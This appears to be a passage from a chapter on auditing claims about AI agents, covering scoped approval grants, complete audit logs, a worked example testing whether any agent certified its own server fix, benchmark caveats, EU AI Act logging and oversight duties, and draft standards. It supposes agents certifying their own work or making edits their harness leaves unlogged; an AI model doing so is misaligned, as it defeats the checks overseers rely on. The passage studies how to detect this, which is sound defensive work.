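A grant that omitted the recipient would not be enough either, because the records would look the same if the person had approved an email to someone else. For the hardening agent, approval to "fix web-07" does not show whether the administrator agreed to change one line or to reinstall the server.

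People do not have to approve every action separately. Under the firm's policy, one grant may list several documents for the same recipient, and an auditor can still check each email against the list. Frequent approval requests may weaken oversight if people start to approve them without reading them.

An approval can also go out of date. Wu, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, propose granting authority only for one exact action with all its arguments filled in. Each grant works only once, and the system must decide again if the action, the policy or the supporting evidence changes. So if an administrator approves a change to a file on web-07 in the afternoon and a colleague edits that file in the evening, the agent may need a new approval to make the change that night.

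Wu and colleagues, who work for a security company, built a small version for money transfers. In each of 100 trials, 32 processes tried to use the same grant at once, and exactly one succeeded. They present this as evidence that the design can run, not that it is ready for production.

An audit log must be complete as well as intact. Sealing agent-2's log doesn't show whether its harness left out an edit, because the sealed entries would be the same either way. A company that advertises "tamper-proof logs" may therefore have an intact record of only some of its agents' actions.

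The conditions are necessary but may not be sufficient. A mail gateway, for instance, covers every email only if the agent has no other way to send one.

### R2 in March

To apply the method to R2, the company first replaces its general reply with a claim about one month:

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In March no agent certified its own fix. |
| Policy | R2, version 2, under which two agents are different if they run under different accounts |
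| Scope | Every certification on the 40 servers from 1 to 31 March |
| Agents' logs | Written by the harness |
| Change log | Written by each server's operating system and sent immediately to a machine that another team runs |
| Certification register | Written by a service that the compliance team runs |
| Contradicted if | One account changed a file as part of a fix and also certified that fix |
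| Supported if | The register is complete and, for every certification, a complete change log shows that only other accounts made the fix |
| Undecidable if | Neither of these holds |

The scope covers certifications because a fix can break R2 only if someone certifies it. A fix made on 28 February may be certified on 1 March, so the change log must include fixes made before March.

Each certification should contain the hash of the repaired file. Otherwise, agent-2 could certify agent-1's fix and then edit the same file, and the certification would appear to cover agent-2's own change. With the hash, the later edit shows up as a new, uncertified change. The company must also ensure that a certification takes effect only once it is in the register, since an agent could otherwise certify a fix without leaving an entry.

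Suppose the register lists 120 certifications. The verdict depends on which other evidence survives:

| State | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the role settings, which let both accounts fix and certify | Undecidable |
| B | All records complete, with a different account behind the fix in all 120 cases | Supported |
| C | As in B, but the change log for web-19 on 12 March is lost, and with it the entries for one certified fix | Undecidable |
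| D | As in C, but the change log also shows that agent-2 made a fix on web-07 that it later certified | Contradicted |

The settings in state A show only what the agents could do. They would be stronger evidence of what the agents did if they prevented any account from holding both roles, but the auditor would still need to know that they were in force all month and that nobody could bypass them to certify a fix.

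In state C, the agents' own logs still show that agent-1 made the fix on web-19 and agent-2 certified it. The lemma applies here because agent-2 may have made an edit that its harness did not log. The auditor should not report a violation either, because the missing entries might have shown that agent-2 changed nothing. The auditor should report the lost log separately, as a failure of record-keeping.

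In state D, the lost log no longer affects the verdict, because the claim covers every certification and a single exception makes it false, whatever the other records show. Supporting the claim is harder, because even one unexamined certification could be an exception.

How much evidence an exception needs depends on the rule. R2 forbids a combination of two acts, so two surviving entries are enough to prove a violation. The email policy requires a grant, so the auditor must show that there was none, which is possible only if the authorization server's log is complete.

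The entries in state D identify only an account. If administrators sometimes borrow agent-2's account, the entries don't show that the agent made the change. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* describes a similar case, in which the mail gateway shows four emails from the agent's account but the agent's log shows three. People may have used the same account, so the records can't show who sent the fourth.

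These verdicts are stricter than ordinary audit opinions, which often rest on a sample and tolerate small errors. In state C, an ordinary auditor might accept 119 confirmed cases out of 120 and mention the gap. That is reasonable if the missing log was lost by chance, but dangerous if somebody could choose which log to lose, because they would choose the one with the violation. The chapter does not cover sampling or tolerable errors.

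The method is untested. The chapter uses records invented for teaching and proposes a test in which researchers would plant known violations in complete records, delete some of the records and count the wrong verdicts.

### A test score is a claim too

Companies' claims about how well a tool performs also need the same precision. The chapter's example is CatchBench, a benchmark by some of the same researchers. One of its tests uses 1,187 agent configurations from six sources to measure how well a method recognises agents with more privileges than their task needs.

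A set of five rules reached an F1 score of 0.654 over all the configurations, not much better than the 0.601 scored by a rule that flags every configuration. The results also varied by source, from 0.411 to 0.961 for the five rules and from 0.154 to 0.763 for flagging everything. On two of the six sources, the five rules did slightly worse than flagging everything. On another source, a rule that looked only at the order of items in the configuration got a perfect score, so that part of the test reflects how its makers built it.

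A buyer of a compliance agent should therefore ask which version the vendor tested, on what data, and how a trivial method would have scored. Even good answers don't show that the agent will do as well on the buyer's own servers.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, imposes duties on the makers and users of AI systems it classes as *high-risk*. Two of its articles cover records and oversight.

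*Article 12*, as the European Commission publishes it, requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. The logs must help people recognise risks and major changes to the system, track its performance after sale, and monitor its operation. The article lists what the log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. That list includes the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result.

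For other systems, Article 12 doesn't specify which events to record for a given claim, who should write the log, or how to show that it is complete. A log that only the harness writes could satisfy the article and still leave R2 undecidable.

*Article 14* on the European Commission's site requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its abilities and limits, and to interpret, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output, and to bring the system to a halt "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar.

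That last requirement would take some work to implement in a hardening agent. If an administrator stops the agent just after a fix but before the login test, the server may be in the state R5 is meant to prevent. To stop safely, the agent would first have to finish the test and, if necessary, roll back the fix.

For remote biometric identification, Article 14 also requires that at least two people separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Like R2, this requirement makes an action depend on a separate check, but it does not apply to other high-risk systems.

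The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use (listed in Annex III of the Act), and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are regulated products or parts of such products (covered by Annex I). The regulation did not change the wording of Articles 12 and 14.

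A system already in use by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company that replaces the model in an exempt agent might lose the exemption.

### When a compliance agent is high-risk

Most compliance agents probably fall outside these duties. Under the product route, the duties apply only if the agent is a regulated product, such as a medical device or toy, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess that product. An agent that hardens office servers is neither a regulated product nor a safety component of one.

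The other route depends on how the system is used. *High-risk AI systems*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists eight areas, including critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement. An agent that checks servers is unlikely to fall under employment, but one that also judges how well individual employees follow the security rules might.

Critical infrastructure, which includes road traffic, important digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, is the difficult case. Only safety components count as high-risk there, and *Recital 55*, as ai-act-law.eu reproduces it, excludes components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes". A recital explains a law's aims but is not a binding rule.

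The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives an example of the exclusion. A system that watches an electricity grid's data networks for intruders is not high-risk. That system only alerts staff and works independently of the systems that control the grid, whereas a hardening agent changes settings and restarts services. If the agent's 40 servers regulated the pressure in a city's water pipes, a bad fix could interrupt the supply.

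The 2026 regulation makes this case harder to classify. Its new definition of a safety component includes a component whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or their property. Under that wording, an agent that can disable a water plant's control servers might qualify, even though its purpose is cybersecurity. The recital supports the opposite reading. The company could reduce the uncertainty by keeping the agent off those servers or by limiting it to reporting findings there.

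The Commission's guidance doesn't settle the question. *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commission published draft guidelines on classification on 19 May 2026, two months before the definition changed. They are not strictly binding, though regulators are likely to follow them. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft also covers groups of agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, so dividing the work among several agents would probably not avoid the duties.

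### Standards still in draft

The Act does not specify what most logs must contain, so technical standards have to supply the detail. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* reports that ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI system logging, reached the final draft stage, the last before publication, on 28 August 2026. A European logging standard, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval at the end of September.

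The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, published the first working-group version of its draft "AI Identity Management System" in September 2026. The draft describes how an agent proves its identity and obtains permission through an authorization server. It requires tamper-evident audit records and does not allow a confirmation in the agent's own interface to count as authorization.

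However, the draft's minimum list of audit fields includes the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect. A log could follow the list and record that the agent sent an email but not to whom, or that it applied a fix but not which file it changed. The draft also leaves each company to choose its own policies and criteria for compliance, and it creates no legal duty.

The US standards institute NIST published two related drafts in the summer of 2026. NIST AI 300-1 contains templates for documenting AI models and data sets but leaves whole systems to later work, so a company that fills in the templates has no defined place to record which version of R2 its monitor enforced or which actions needed approval. NIST AI 200-2 covers evaluating AI systems. In August 2025, NIST had already proposed a set of control overlays, some of them for AI agents. An overlay adapts NIST's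 general catalogue of security controls to one kind of system.

The chapter recommends that standards require a second writer to record every kind of action with serious consequences, and require regular comparison of the two records. For R2, the servers' change log and the certification register would serve as the second record. A second record can create privacy problems, so it should contain only what the decision rule needs, and the company should limit who can read it and how long it is kept.

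### What an approver understood

Better records would still not show whether an approver understood what they approved. Suppose an administrator receives a list of 40 fixes and approves it after twenty seconds. The records can show the list, the account that approved it and the time taken. An approval that fast is good evidence that the administrator did not read everything, but taking twenty minutes would be weak evidence of understanding, since the administrator may have been doing something else.

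Article 14 requires a system that *enables* people to understand it and to remain aware of automation bias, but it doesn't require proof that they understood. An auditor can check whether the approval screen showed the exact change and its risks, but not whether the administrator understood them. The company could add a few deliberately faulty fixes to the lists and count how many the administrators reject. This would measure how attentive they usually are, though not whether they understood a particular fix.

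Rules that depend on what a message means raise a different problem, because complete records may not show whether the agent complied. The chapter's example is a rule that an agent must disclose "no identifying information". An auditor who has every word the agent sent may still be unsure whether a job title and a town identify someone. The company can make the decision rule more definite, for instance by having two reviewers read each message and counting a violation if either finds identifying details. The records can then show what the reviewers concluded, but both reviewers may be wrong.

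Even R2 depends on such a choice. Version 2 treats two accounts as two agents, so the records in state B support the claim even if both accounts run the same model. If the company wants a stricter version 3, the certification register also has to record which model or person certified each fix.
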